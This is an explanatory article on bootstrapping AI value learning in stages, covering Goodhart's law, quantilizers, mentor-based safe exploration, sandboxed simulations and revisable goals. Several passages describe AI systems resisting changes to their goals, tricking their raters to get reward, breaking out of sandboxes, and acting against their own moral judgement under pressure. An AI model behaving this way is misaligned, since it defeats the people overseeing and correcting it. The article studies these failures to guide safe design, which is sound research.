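# Bootstrapping value learning from a limited, safe starting system

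## Why an AI's values might have to be taught in stages

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. One approach is value learning, in which an AI infers what people want from evidence such as their ratings, corrections and choices, rather than being given a complete goal in advance. Some researchers propose to do this in stages. They would begin with a starting system limited enough that people can undo its mistakes, and use human feedback to shape its values as it becomes more capable. A capability step is any increase in what the system can do or is allowed to do, such as gaining new tools, getting more freedom to act or being replaced by a stronger successor. The approach is called bootstrapping because each stage is meant to help people reach the next one safely.

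The case for teaching an AI values in stages rests on a timing problem that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An unintelligent AI may be unable to represent any value that is meaningful to people. For example, a program with no concept of a person can't have the goal of treating people well. If its builders wait until the AI is superintelligent, far beyond people in nearly every kind of thinking, it will have the concepts, but by then it may be able to resist "our attempt to meddle with its motivation system". It would also have a reason to resist, since changing its goals would make it do less to achieve its current ones. Bostrom calls the task of getting an AI to pursue human goals the value-loading problem. In *Superintelligence 20*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, Katja Grace (2015) writes that Bostrom sees limits on what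 the AI can do as a temporary measure, and that somebody must eventually choose its motives.

Bostrom goes through eight ways of instilling values:

- Explicit representation: programmers write the values in code by hand.
- Evolutionary selection: people breed digital agents and keep the ones whose values they like.
- Reinforcement learning: people reward the system for acting as they would wish.
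- Associative value accretion: the system acquires values from experience, roughly as humans seem to.
- Motivational scaffolding: the system runs on a simple interim goal until it can represent better ones, and people then swap the goal out.
- Value learning: people give the system a criterion for what is valuable, and it works out what the criterion implies.
- Emulation modulation: people start from a computer emulation of a human brain and adjust its motives with the digital equivalent of drugs.
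- Institution design: people build the system out of many agents and organise them so that the whole behaves well.

Accretion, scaffolding and value learning all assume that the system acquires its values while it learns about the world. The staged proposals are based mostly on these three approaches.

### Reward, learned values and Goodhart's law

In reinforcement learning, a training process assigns a number, called a reward, to what a system has just done, and adjusts the system to make highly rewarded actions more likely. The reward is easy to compute in a game, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so developers of language models use human feedback. People compare outputs and mark the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns from those marks to predict how people would rate an output. The developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the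 reward model scores highly. Most of this scoring happens without a person checking it, so the training pushes the language model towards predicted ratings, and even a person's actual rating is only evidence of what they wanted.

An agent's world-model represents and predicts its surroundings. Its value function is the learned part that scores how good a state, thought or plan is. A chess program's world-model predicts where the pieces will stand three moves from now, and its value function scores that position as bad. The two can mature at different speeds, which is roughly the timing problem. An agent could have a detailed picture of people while its value function gives their welfare no weight.

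A system that learns values also differs from one that maximises reward. Grace (2015), in *Superintelligence 21*, gives the example of an owner who keeps calling certain actions "friendly". A reward maximiser tries to get the owner to say the word as often as possible, and tricking the owner into saying it would count as success. A value learner treats the word as evidence of something hidden, so a trick would only make that evidence less reliable. One commenter on Grace's notes doubted that training examples could separate the two, since "steal the reward button" fits the examples as well as "please the owner" does. Daniel Dewey had formalised the idea of a value learner in 2011. His agent has a pool of possible utility functions (rules that score outcomes). It gives each a probability based on what it has observed, then picks the action with the highest expected score across the pool.

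The timing problem remains. The reference page *Value Learning* (2024) on the forum LessWrong argues that value learning gets better as the system gets more capable, but needs something like human-level general ability before it works. Something else has to keep the system safe until then. Rohin Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, lists ways a sound method could still fail in practice. The system might act on its estimate of human values before the estimate has settled, or meet situations so unlike its training data that the estimate no longer holds.

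Then there is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops tracking its target when someone optimises it hard. A small calculation shows how. Suppose each option has a true value V and a measured score M = V + E, where E is an error unrelated to V, and both average zero. Choosing the option with the highest M selects partly for value and partly for lucky error. If V and E both follow bell curves, an option with score m has an expected true value of

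m × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)).

When value and error have equal variances, on average half of a high score is error, so a higher score still means more value, but less than it appears. If the error instead has a heavy tail, so that a few rare options have enormous errors, the highest scores come almost entirely from error, and the expected value of the top-scoring option falls back towards the average. An AI that can deceive or pressure the people who rate it has options with errors this large.

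### Two ways for a system to grow

A system can grow through successors, where developers train a stronger model, perhaps with the old one's help, and replace the old one with it. It can also grow through within-lifetime learning, where a single agent keeps learning while it operates, as a person does.

Bostrom's problem is more serious for an agent that keeps learning than for a series of successor models. If an AI resists new goals only once it is running on old ones, Grace asks, why not leave it switched off until it is clever enough to understand human values? She answers that it probably has to run to become knowledgeable, because it gets its concepts from dealing with the world. With successors, the builders can train and test each model before they let it act, but good values in one model don't guarantee good values in the next. An agent that keeps learning carries its values forward,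 but they may drift as it learns, and there is no release date by which anyone has to check them.

### Worley's argument for bootstrapping

Gordon Worley (2021), in *Bootstrapped Alignment*, turned Goodhart's law into an argument that bootstrapping is the only realistic option left. It runs as follows:

1. Optimisation always produces Goodhart effects, because every choice rests on an observation and not on the thing itself. Gentler methods, such as settling for a good-enough option or choosing at random among the better ones, only slow the effects down.
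2. So if people align an AI by optimising for alignment, then under enough optimisation pressure it will fail to become aligned or fail to stay aligned.
3. So an AI that is to be aligned for good has to get there by a method that doesn't rely on optimisation.

If this is right, it rules out much alignment research as a final answer, including debate (two AIs argue in front of a human judge) and inverse reinforcement learning (an AI infers a person's goals from their behaviour). Worley sees three options left. The first is to build no AI, which he thinks unrealistic unless industrial civilisation collapses. The second is to build Friendly AI, an older term for a system whose designers make it aligned from the start, for example with a mathematical proof, but he sees little progress there. The third is to use mild optimisation to get an AI aligned well enough not to cause a catastrophe, then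 use that AI to help build the Friendly one. He dislikes this option because the weakly aligned system might turn out more capable than anyone intended, and its builders probably wouldn't notice.

Readers pressed Worley in the comments on what "optimisation" means. He answered that it means choosing one thing over another to make the world look a certain way, and that it needs little more than a feedback loop and a signal. This definition is so wide that it covers the designers of a Friendly AI choosing what to prove about it. Worley conceded that their choice is "still technically optimization", though constrained as tightly as possible. The methods he permits therefore differ only in degree from the ones he rules out.

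The second premise looks the most doubtful, however, because an imperfect measure guarantees some Goodhart effect but not failure. In the bell-curve case above, optimising harder keeps increasing real value, while in the heavy-tailed case it stops doing so. Which case applies depends on the errors in the measure, on whether the system can exploit them, and on whether people repair the measure as they go (one commenter asked what happens if they do). Worley's own remedy also depends on Goodhart effects not always causing failure, because a weakly aligned AI is safe only if a modest Goodhart effect does modest harm. The argument still supports the narrower claim that nobody should trust a fixed measure under growing optimisation pressure. This is a decent reason to teach values in stages, improving the measure before raising the pressure, but a weaker reason to expect a final stage at which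 the problem goes away.

### Davis's objection, and what language models have changed

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought Bostrom was wrong about which part of the problem is difficult. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, his review of Bostrom's book, Davis (2014) called an understanding of contemporary human ethics "one of the easier problems facing AI". Bostrom credits a superintelligence with great powers of social manipulation, and Davis argued that it couldn't manipulate people well without knowing what they consider moral. He saw no remaining technical obstacle to having an AI that understands morality obey it. He suggested picking a set of admirable people who are now dead, so that the AI can't manipulate their preferences, and instructing it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He granted that this needs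 an AI with very powerful understanding, but added that the same is true of all of Bostrom's solutions.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that worked on the risks of advanced AI, replied to Davis within months. In *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015), MIRI argued that an AI could understand human morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without acquiring them. MIRI also argued that the timing problem applies to Davis's own proposal. If programmers implement the rule early, they have to define "admirable person" and "disapprove" themselves, and they will get the definitions wrong. If they wait and let a capable AI interpret the rule, they need some prior reason to trust its interpretation. MIRI wrote that the whole field is new and difficult because researchers don't know how to start this bootstrapping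 process with any confidence.

Davis has since turned out to be largely right about understanding. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined a set of moral dilemmas for which professional philosophers had written checklists of the points a good analysis should cover. Earlier work had graded models' free-form answers against these checklists, and strong models scored only around 60–75%. Zhu and Lazar instead had the models write checklists, as the philosophers had. On 100 cases, the checklists from three large commercial models captured 83.6% to 89.0% of what the philosophers had included.

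The number deserves some suspicion, because a language model did the judging and a long list of sensible points will overlap with most other such lists. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, reached 81.2%, which suggests either that models easily learn moral considerations from ordinary text or that the test is easy. Zhu and Lazar limit their claim to structured dilemmas, and they cite work in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%. Still, Bostrom worried that an AI short of superintelligence might be unable to represent human values at all, and that worry is out of date for today's language models. People can now try to shape a system's values once it has the relevant concepts but before it is superintelligent.

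Later evidence also supports MIRI's side of the exchange. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested small open models on 248 short scenarios, separately asking which option the person in the story should choose and putting the model in that person's role. In one scenario, a hospital administrator named Dana can report the true average emergency-room wait of thirty-eight minutes, or change it to twenty-nine and secure a bonus that pays for three jobs, including her own. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct judged the honest figure right, but when it played Dana, it entered twenty-nine in 20 of 32 runs. Across the scenarios that passed screening, it took the action it had judged wrong about one time in five, more often than in matched versions without the pressure.

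The more telling comparison is between Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3, which start from the same pretrained weights, and so the same knowledge, but were trained differently afterwards. Meta's model showed the gap between judgement and action, while the test detected no gap in Tulu 3. The later training therefore determined whether the model acted on what it knew. This evidence comes from a single-author preprint about small models choosing from menus. The models could reason before judging but had to answer immediately with a letter when acting, which probably explains part of the gap, because the gap shrank when they reasoned about the stakes first. People show a similar inconsistency. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that ten models professed on a questionnaire with the options they picked in everyday dilemmas and found a correlation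 of about 0.3. For 47 human participants, it was about 0.4.

### The steps of the task

Most of the difficulty now lies in getting a system to pursue the values it can already describe, and to go on pursuing them as it grows. The work divides into eight steps, and a project would go through them again at each capability step:

1. Choose a starting system and limit what it can do.
2. Give it goals that people can still revise, perhaps a simple scaffold goal to begin with.
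3. Teach it to treat feedback as evidence of what people want.
4. Attach values to new concepts as it learns them.
5. Read what it has learned, using other AI systems to help describe its internal states.
6. Strengthen the overseer, meaning the person, group or human-and-AI team whose judgments train or correct the system, so that it can still judge a more capable one.
7. Correct the system while it keeps learning in use.
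8. Decide whether the evidence justifies going further.

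## Choosing a starting system and limiting it

A starting system has to be weak but still know something about people. These requirements conflict, so most proposals start with a fairly capable system and limit what it knows, how hard it optimises, which tasks it takes on or how much it does without asking. Each limit has its own drawback and stops working at a different point in the system's growth.

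### Limited knowledge

A system can learn a great deal without acting. In passive prediction, it is trained only to predict the next piece of recorded data, such as the next word of a text. Wrong predictions during training hurt nobody, so this avoids the danger of learning by trial and error. However, the records show the results of other people's actions, not the system's own. For example, patients on the strongest drugs often die sooner because doctors give those drugs to the sickest patients. A predictor that had learned only the correlation would wrongly advise against prescribing them. The protection also ends once people act on the predictions. If depositors believe a forecast that their bank will fail, they can cause the failure by withdrawing their money.

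Katja Grace suggested that an AI would probably have to run in the world before it became knowledgeable. But language models got most of their concepts from passive prediction, so a system limited to passive prediction can learn more than her suggestion implied. This limit restricts only what the system does, so it can still learn whatever is in the data, including how computers work and how people test AI systems.

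Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, proposed the reverse arrangement, in which the system acts freely but lives in a simulated world whose inhabitants know nothing of ours. The simplest version is a text adventure run by a language model, a more complex one resembles the building game Minecraft, and the most complex are fantasy worlds. In the fantasy worlds, magic replaces technology, so an agent can discover a doomsday weapon without encountering the idea of a computer. Agents grow up among other agents and learn to predict what they want. Cannell hopes to connect these predictions to the agent's own goals through proxy matching, which belongs to a later step. Human judges watch from outside and score how each agent treats the others. In the hardest test, an agent that has won power over its world must choose between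 keeping that power and giving up its own life to bring the others back.

Information flows only outwards. The agents don't know that anyone is judging them, and the scores never reach them as a reward, so they can't learn to please the judges. Cannell thinks ignorance would contain even a very clever agent, because what a mind can do depends on what its civilisation already knows. If John von Neumann had been raised in a village in 400 BCE, he might at best have become a Pythagoras, and more likely a farmer. Cannell wouldn't try this with an AI that had read much of the internet, because it could be hard to contain if it were even moderately superhuman, and its knowledge of simulations would spoil the test. He worries that religion could also spoil the test, because an agent that expects divine judgement has a selfish reason to be kind. The designers would therefore have to write belief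 systems that don't reward altruism.

Cannell estimates that using a simulation adds about one training run. If a project needs N exploratory runs anyway, it can do them in simulation and then train a final version outside, for N + 1 in all. *Blog post review*, a response on the blog Bayesian Investor, liked much of the idea but thought computing costs would probably make it impractical. A simulated village might be enough to expose a psychopath, but people would need a larger society to see how an agent treats outsiders. A small world might also make the agent less ambitious than it would be in ours. If the world instead appears to offer astronomical resources, the agent may try to build a planet-sized computer, which the simulation can't supply. The blogger was fairly confident that researchers could prevent a breakout if that were their top priority, but less confident if they were balancing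 it against other goals. A commenter thought computing power was a smaller problem than the lack of other inhabitants with humanlike minds, which a useful test would need.

The commenter's objection has weakened, since language models can now play humanlike characters. But these characters know about our world, and an agent could learn about it by talking to them, so the designers would have to screen everything the characters say. Even if they succeed, the protection lasts only while the design is being tested in simulation, because the developers then train a new copy of it in the real world, with real knowledge.

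### Limited optimisation

As the previous section described, Gordon Worley dismissed choosing at random among the better options because it would only slow Goodhart effects, not stop them. Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, make this idea precise and have a guarantee that an ordinary maximiser lacks.

A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution, meaning a set of possible actions with a probability for each, which people consider acceptably safe. It could be a record of what human workers do in the same situation. The quantilizer also needs a score for each action, which may be badly flawed, and a fraction q. It then works like this:

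1. Rank all the actions from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Go down the ranking and keep actions until their probabilities under the trusted distribution add up to q.
3. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to their trusted probabilities.

With q = 1 the system just imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches zero it turns into a maximiser.

The guarantee takes two lines to derive. Write γ(a) for the trusted probability of action a. The actions that survive step 2 have a total probability of q, so to make them add up to one, the quantilizer divides each by q. Every other action gets zero. So no action has a probability above γ(a)/q. Let c(a) be the harm an action does, which is never negative. Then

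expected harm = Σ p(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × expected harm under the trusted distribution.

If a worker's typical action has a one in a million chance of causing some disaster, and q = 1/100, the quantilizer's chance of causing it is at most 100 in a million, or one in 10,000.

The derivation doesn't depend on the errors in the score, so the bound holds even in the heavy-tailed case, where optimising harder stops producing any real value. It also holds without anyone knowing what the harm is. In the worst case, every harmful action lands in the top hundredth, as one would expect if the harmful actions are the ones that get mistakenly high scores. A familiar approximation is to sample n answers from a language model and keep the best-scoring one. This raises the chance of a harmful answer by at most a factor of n, because the chosen answer can be harmful only if at least one of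 the n samples is.

This protection limits how well a quantilizer can perform. If only one trusted action in a million is good enough for the job, q has to be about one in a million, and the bound on the probability of the disaster in the example rises to 100%. A quantilizer can perform as well as its human models occasionally do, but it can't safely do things they would almost never think of.

Repetition also weakens the guarantee. Over 10,000 actions, the bound in the example allows one expected disaster, against 0.01 for the workers. If a disaster takes three particular moves in a row and the system quantilizes each move separately, the factors multiply, so the bound is 100 × 100 × 100, or a million times the workers' rate. The developers can avoid this by quantilizing over whole plans, but then they need a trusted distribution of whole plans.

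A quantilizer stops protecting when its human record no longer describes its situation. A clerk who emails one customer does little damage with a poor choice of words, while a system that sends the same email to ten million people may do a lot. The 1/q bound is still true, but the harm on its right-hand side has changed, and the human record gives no estimate of the new figure. People would have to build a new trusted distribution at each capability step, perhaps from the previous system's checked behaviour. (Recursive quantilizers, which turn the rule on the system's own way of interpreting feedback, come up under that step.)

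### Limited scope

A system that wants to stay within a small job has what Bostrom calls domesticity. According to *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), a blog post on the relevant chapter of his book, he argues that nobody can say how a superintelligence should behave in general, because this would mean settling every trade-off in advance, but that saying how it should behave in one situation might be feasible. The standard example is an oracle, an AI whose only goal is to answer questions correctly, usually from inside a confined environment.

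Even with this harmless-sounding goal, an AI that seeks certainty about its answers has a reason to acquire as many resources as it can to check them. Telling it to keep its impact small is not enough, because its idea of a small impact has to match ours. For example, a person who asks for a quiet street may want the neighbours to turn their music down, but a system could evict the neighbours and still count its impact as small because it affected only one street. Domesticity therefore requires some of the value learning it was supposed to make safe.

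Developers do better to limit a system's scope from outside, by training it on one task or allowing it only to produce text. These limits work whatever the system's goals are. But a system trained on a narrow task gets feedback only on that task, which is a drawback when the aim is to teach values. A chess program, for example, gets no evidence about privacy. Question answering is a better compromise, since people can ask about anything and rate the answers before anyone acts on them.

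People can also remove this limit without noticing. If a programmer writes a loop that asks a model which command to run next, runs it, and feeds the result back as the next question, the question-answering system becomes an agent even though the model hasn't changed. *Blog post review* remarks that OpenAI seems to have underestimated its language model GPT-3 by thinking of it as an oracle. Even without the loop, a question-answering system affects the world through the people who follow its advice, and they check the advice less as it gets better.

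### Limited independence

Under the remaining limit, the system can act in the real world but must ask a person, usually called the mentor or advisor, when it is unsure. The theory behind this limit starts from an impossibility result. An agent must choose between two buttons, one that gives high reward forever and one that gives none forever, and it can't undo the choice. The agent has no information about which is which, so no learning method can do well both in this world and in the one with the buttons swapped.

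In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) uses "trap" to mean a state that permanently destroys value. Most guarantees for reinforcement learning assume there are no traps, or that somebody resets the agent after each attempt. Methods that explore at random will eventually fall into every trap they come across.

Kosoy assumes that the world is one of a finite number of hypotheses, each with finitely many states and actions. She also assumes a "sane" advisor. In every state, the advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap, and has at least some small probability, ε, of taking the best long-term action. The agent then proceeds as follows:

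1. It picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while.
2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis that it hasn't ruled out. If under any of them the advisor would never take this action here, it hands the move to the advisor.
3. It updates its beliefs on what happens, drops any hypothesis that has become too improbable, and after a fixed interval picks again.

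Any action the advisor might take is safe by assumption, so the check in step 2 keeps the agent out of traps. The agent asks only when its hypotheses disagree about the advisor, so the answers gradually eliminate hypotheses, and the agent eventually has little left to ask about.

Kosoy proves that if the agent plans h steps ahead, the number of requests it makes over its whole life grows like h^(1/4), and the share of achievable reward it loses shrinks like h^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, a horizon of 10,000 steps gives 10 requests and a 10% loss, and a horizon of 100 million gives 100 requests and a 1% loss. The agent can also end up much better than its advisor, since even an advisor who acts at random counts as sane in a world without traps.

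The constants are large, however. Kosoy's worst-case bound on the loss contains the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With 100 hypotheses, that factor is 1,000, and even if every other constant were one, the horizon would have to exceed a trillion steps before the bound ruled anything out. The agent also needs someone to give it the reward function from the start, so it learns how the world works and how its advisor behaves, but not what to value.

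A more basic problem is that people aren't sane in Kosoy's sense. Her advisor must never enter a trap, while people start wars and hand over powers that they can't take back. The method depends heavily on the advisor's sanity, because the agent treats any action the advisor might take as safe. If it learns from a person who sometimes enters traps, it will eventually enter one without asking. Assuming a sane advisor also removes a hard part of value learning, because an agent that can trust every demonstration never has to work out which human actions were mistakes.

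### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) makes weaker assumptions about both the world and the mentor. The agent has a list of possible world-models, which may be infinite but must include the true one. The mentor can be anyone whose behaviour matches an entry on a similar list. The paper also assumes that the rewards the agent actually receives always stay above some small positive amount.

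The agent ranks its world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, say 95%. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. Suppose it assigns 90% probability to a model in which a new action yields a reward of 0.9, and 8% to a model in which the same action yields nothing. The mentor's usual action yields 0.6 in both. An agent that maximizes expected reward would try the new action, which is worth at least 0.81 on average. With a 95% threshold, the agent has to keep both models, so the new action has a worst case of zero and the agent chooses the mentor's action. With an 85% threshold, it would keep only the first model and try the new action.

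An agent like this would never explore, so it sometimes defers to the mentor. At each step, it randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If that estimate exceeds the agent's worst-case estimate for itself by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. They also prove a safety result about events that have never happened before. Designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that, for any event in a class they choose, it will probably never be the first to cause that event. They don't need to be able to describe the event. The mentor might still cause it, so a fallible mentor weakens the protection, but the proof still holds.

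They also explain why people might be safer to imitate than to consult as inspectors. A mentor may not recognise that a complicated series of actions ends in disaster, but for the same reason is unlikely to stumble on it. This partly answers the worry about traps, because it covers traps too intricate for people to find but not those people regularly fall into.

The design has serious drawbacks. In general, nobody can compute the agent's beliefs, and Cohen and Hutter offer the design as an idealisation to approximate. In earlier experiments that they cite, extreme pessimism did more harm than good. The safety result also applies to both good and bad novelty, so a setting that prevents unprecedented accidents may also prevent unprecedented benefits, such as a new cure.

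### Asking when a case is unfamiliar

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent asks a mentor for help when its situation looks unlike anything it has asked about before, instead of using probabilities over world-models. On each step, the agent either acts or queries the mentor. The payoff is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of surviving the whole run. The agent never sees these payoffs, because in real life one can observe only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

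The first result is negative. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor would never cause one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own right answer. With 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 queries, at least 9,000 sections never receive a query, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. In this example, each wrong guess has an average chance of one in 40,000 of causing a catastrophe. The agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly one in 77,000.

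To avoid this, Plaut and colleagues add two assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. The second, which they call local generalization, is that knowledge carries over between similar cases. If the agent does in situation x what the mentor would have done in x′, the added risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. With L = 2 and a distance of 0.001, the added risk is at most 0.002.

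The algorithm follows from these assumptions. The agent keeps a weighted set of guesses about the mentor's policy and refines them with occasional random queries. At each step, it chooses an action based on its current guess. It takes that action only if it has seen the mentor do the same in a sufficiently similar case, and otherwise asks the mentor. The guesses keep the number of mistakes low, and requiring a similar case keeps the harm from each mistake small.

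The sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), guarantees fewer requests, but its bound on the total risk shrinks more slowly as runs get longer. It also extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in worlds with unlimited states and no resets. If a single number describes each situation, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about a million requests over 100 million steps, or 1% of steps. It also makes about 100 mistakes, each of which adds at most one in 10,000 to the risk, for a total of 1%. Over a trillion steps, requests fall to 0.1% of steps and the total risk to 0.1%. The total risk falls because the designers set a stricter standard of familiarity for longer runs.

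With more numbers per situation, the agent has to ask much more often. For n numbers and T steps, the share of steps with a request is about T^(−1/(2n+2)):

| Numbers describing a situation | 1 million steps | 100 million steps | 1 trillion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 18% | 10% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 53% | 43% | 28% |

If the agent represents its situation with ten numbers, it would need 10^44 steps to bring requests down to 1%. This is a worst-case figure, and real situations are more regular, but a language model represents its situation with thousands of numbers. The proof shows that requests can become rare, but it gives no useful estimate of how long that would take for a system of that size.

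The sequel also compares the three approaches. Kosoy assumes finitely many states, so the agent can eventually ask about every one, but in real life the same state never occurs twice. Cohen and Hutter's reward guarantee compares the agent with the mentor from the agent's current state, so an agent already stuck in a trap counts as doing well if the mentor could do no better from there. In the sequel, the agent and mentor start from the same state, and every trap the agent enters counts against it. However, the sequel's agent aims only to match the mentor's performance, while Kosoy's can eventually outperform a safe but mediocre advisor.

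This approach depends heavily on how distance between cases is measured. Plaut and colleagues use the example of spots on an X-ray, where 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually mean about the same risk. If the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, a good measure has to place the two spots far apart. The agent only needs to know how far the current case is from the nearest relevant one, not the whole measure. But if its detector misses an unfamiliar case, the agent will act confidently when it should have asked for help.

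Help-seeking protects a growing system only in situations the mentor can handle safely. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe in some application, it may be better to avoid the application. They also assume the mentor follows a fixed policy, so their theory doesn't cover a system that learns to persuade its mentor. Even if a system rarely asks for help at one capability step, its requests ought to jump at the next, because new tools bring new actions and unfamiliar situations. If requests don't jump, the people in charge should suspect that the detector is missing unfamiliar situations before they credit the system with good judgement.

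### Where a present-day language model starts

Value training for a language model begins when developers first train it on human judgments of its answers. By then it has finished pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, so its knowledge is no longer limited. It can describe computers, simulations and the ways people test AI systems, which are the concepts Cannell wanted to keep out. Developers could filter these concepts from the text and start again, but they would have to keep what the same text teaches about people, which is the reason to start with a language model.

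The model isn't inherently narrow in scope either, since it learned to continue any kind of text. It also lacks the kind of help-seeking the theorems cover. Developers can train it to ask questions when it is unsure, but it doesn't have an explicit list of world-models or a distance measure that anyone has shown to satisfy local generalization. They can still restrict it from outside by withholding tools and requiring a person's approval for anything irreversible.

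Limited optimisation is still possible at this point, because the pretrained model is itself a probability distribution over answers. The model may not be trustworthy, though, since it imitates careless and malicious writers along with the rest. Sampling a few answers and keeping the best gives a bound like a quantilizer's, but reinforcement learning doesn't. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, measured by KL divergence, which averages the log of how much more likely each answer has become. Because it is an average, it can stay low even when a rare answer becomes much more likely. If the pretrained model would cause a harm once in a million tries, a quantilizer with q = 1/100 has a divergence of about 4.6 and causes that harm at most once in 10,000 tries, but another model with the same divergence could cause it 38% of the time.

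Developers can also choose a smaller model. In Zhu and Lazar's test, a model with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) listed moral considerations nearly as well as the large commercial models. If that result holds on harder tests, a project could begin teaching values to a system that understands them reasonably well and can't do much else.

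## Giving the system goals that people can still revise

A limited starting system still needs a goal while people teach it. In Bostrom's motivational scaffolding, people give the system a temporary scaffold goal, such as answering factual questions correctly, until they can replace it with a better one.

Only the builders regard this goal as temporary, so the system has a reason to defend it. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length design for a benevolent AI, gives the example of a system with three goals whose programmers want to delete one. If the system stops them, it will continue to pursue all three, and if it lets them, it will pursue only two. Stopping them is therefore better by its current goals, and the system can reach that conclusion without a survival instinct.

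Scaffolding gives a system temporary goals that its builders later replace. The system may have reason to resist the replacement, since it would then stop pursuing its current goals, but a weak system can't act on that reason. Scaffolding can therefore work if the builders replace the goals early enough, though they have to wait until the system is capable enough to represent the new ones.

People let experience change their values all their lives, and a participant in the reading group for *Superintelligence 20* asked why an AI should be different. Bostrom answered partly that a utility function doesn't describe people well. Participants added that people can't reliably edit themselves, don't have clear access to their final goals, and underestimate how far their values have already shifted. A system that its designers understood well enough to build might lack these protections. Language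 models are a less clear case, since nobody wrote down their goals and the models may not have clear access to them either.

### Whether a system can learn a final goal

Builders could avoid the swap if the system learned better goals by itself. But according to an old philosophical argument, no agent can learn a final goal, meaning one that it pursues for its own sake. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, traces the argument to Aristotle and Hume and restates it for machines. Learning means correcting errors, and an error is a distance from some standard. The chess program AlphaZero learns to value its queen because it tends to lose without one, but it will sacrifice the queen to win the game, because winning is its standard. To revise the goal of winning too, it would need a further standard, and that standard would have been its real final goal all along.

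Bostrom answers that a value learner keeps the same final goal and changes only its beliefs about what that goal is. For example, its goal could be to realise whatever values somebody has described in a sealed envelope. It can't open the envelope, but it can make better guesses by learning about whoever wrote the description. Petersen accepts this and adds that the goal has to start out vague, or there would be nothing to find out. He compares the learner to Scrooge, who seems to change his final goal from hoarding wealth to spreading good cheer. One could also say that Scrooge always wanted to be happy and was wrong about how to achieve it.

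A vague goal has its own danger, because the agent may interpret it in whatever way is easiest to satisfy. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", as when someone who can't reach the grapes decides that they never wanted them. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent that updates its values is selecting its future values. Suppose an agent is about to learn whether its job is to sweep a floor or cure a disease. Sweeping is easier to do well, so the agent has a reason to ask someone likely to say "sweep".

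Treating the answer as evidence about a fixed goal removes this motive, at least in theory. If the agent knows that somebody always says "sweep", it learns nothing from hearing it. An agent that follows the rules of probability also can't expect any question to push its beliefs in a chosen direction. If it is 50% sure that its job is sweeping, the average of its possible confidence levels after the answer, weighted by how likely each answer is, must also be 50%.

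Petersen proposes to build the vague goal from several simple ones. To illustrate the problem of combining them, he uses the example of Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who had to choose between jobs at Harvard and Columbia. In Petersen's invented scores for research, comfort and culture, Harvard gets 7, 8 and 4, and Columbia gets 5, 6 and 9. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61, but with weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. Because the choice also depends on the weights, a designer who supplies only the simple goals leaves much of the value learning undone.

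### Goals as hypotheses

Yudkowsky's design also relies on a fixed goal that the system knows only imperfectly. He calls the goal Friendliness, and the system treats its current description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about something outside itself. He contrasts this with two designs that fail. If a system's goal is to satisfy whatever its "Friendliness" file contains, it can succeed by writing something easier in the file. If its goal is the particular description now in the file, it won't rewrite the description, but it will defend it against its programmers. A system that treats the description as an approximation has no reason to do either, because rewriting the file wouldn't change what Friendliness is, and a correction from the programmers may improve the description.

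The programmers' statements then count as evidence, and Yudkowsky works through an example. The system is 90% sure that an action is Friendly. Its model of the programmers is as follows:

| | They approve | They condemn | They say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action is Friendly | 80% | 0.01% | 19.99% |
| The action is unFriendly | 1% | 90% | 9% |

If the programmers condemn the action, the probability that it is unFriendly becomes

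(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.0001) = 99.9%.

A single sentence from the programmers overturned the system's 90% confidence that the action was Friendly. Approval would have raised that confidence to 99.86%. Silence would have raised it to 95.2%, because programmers are more likely to comment on bad actions. Counting silence as mild approval makes sense only if the programmers were watching.

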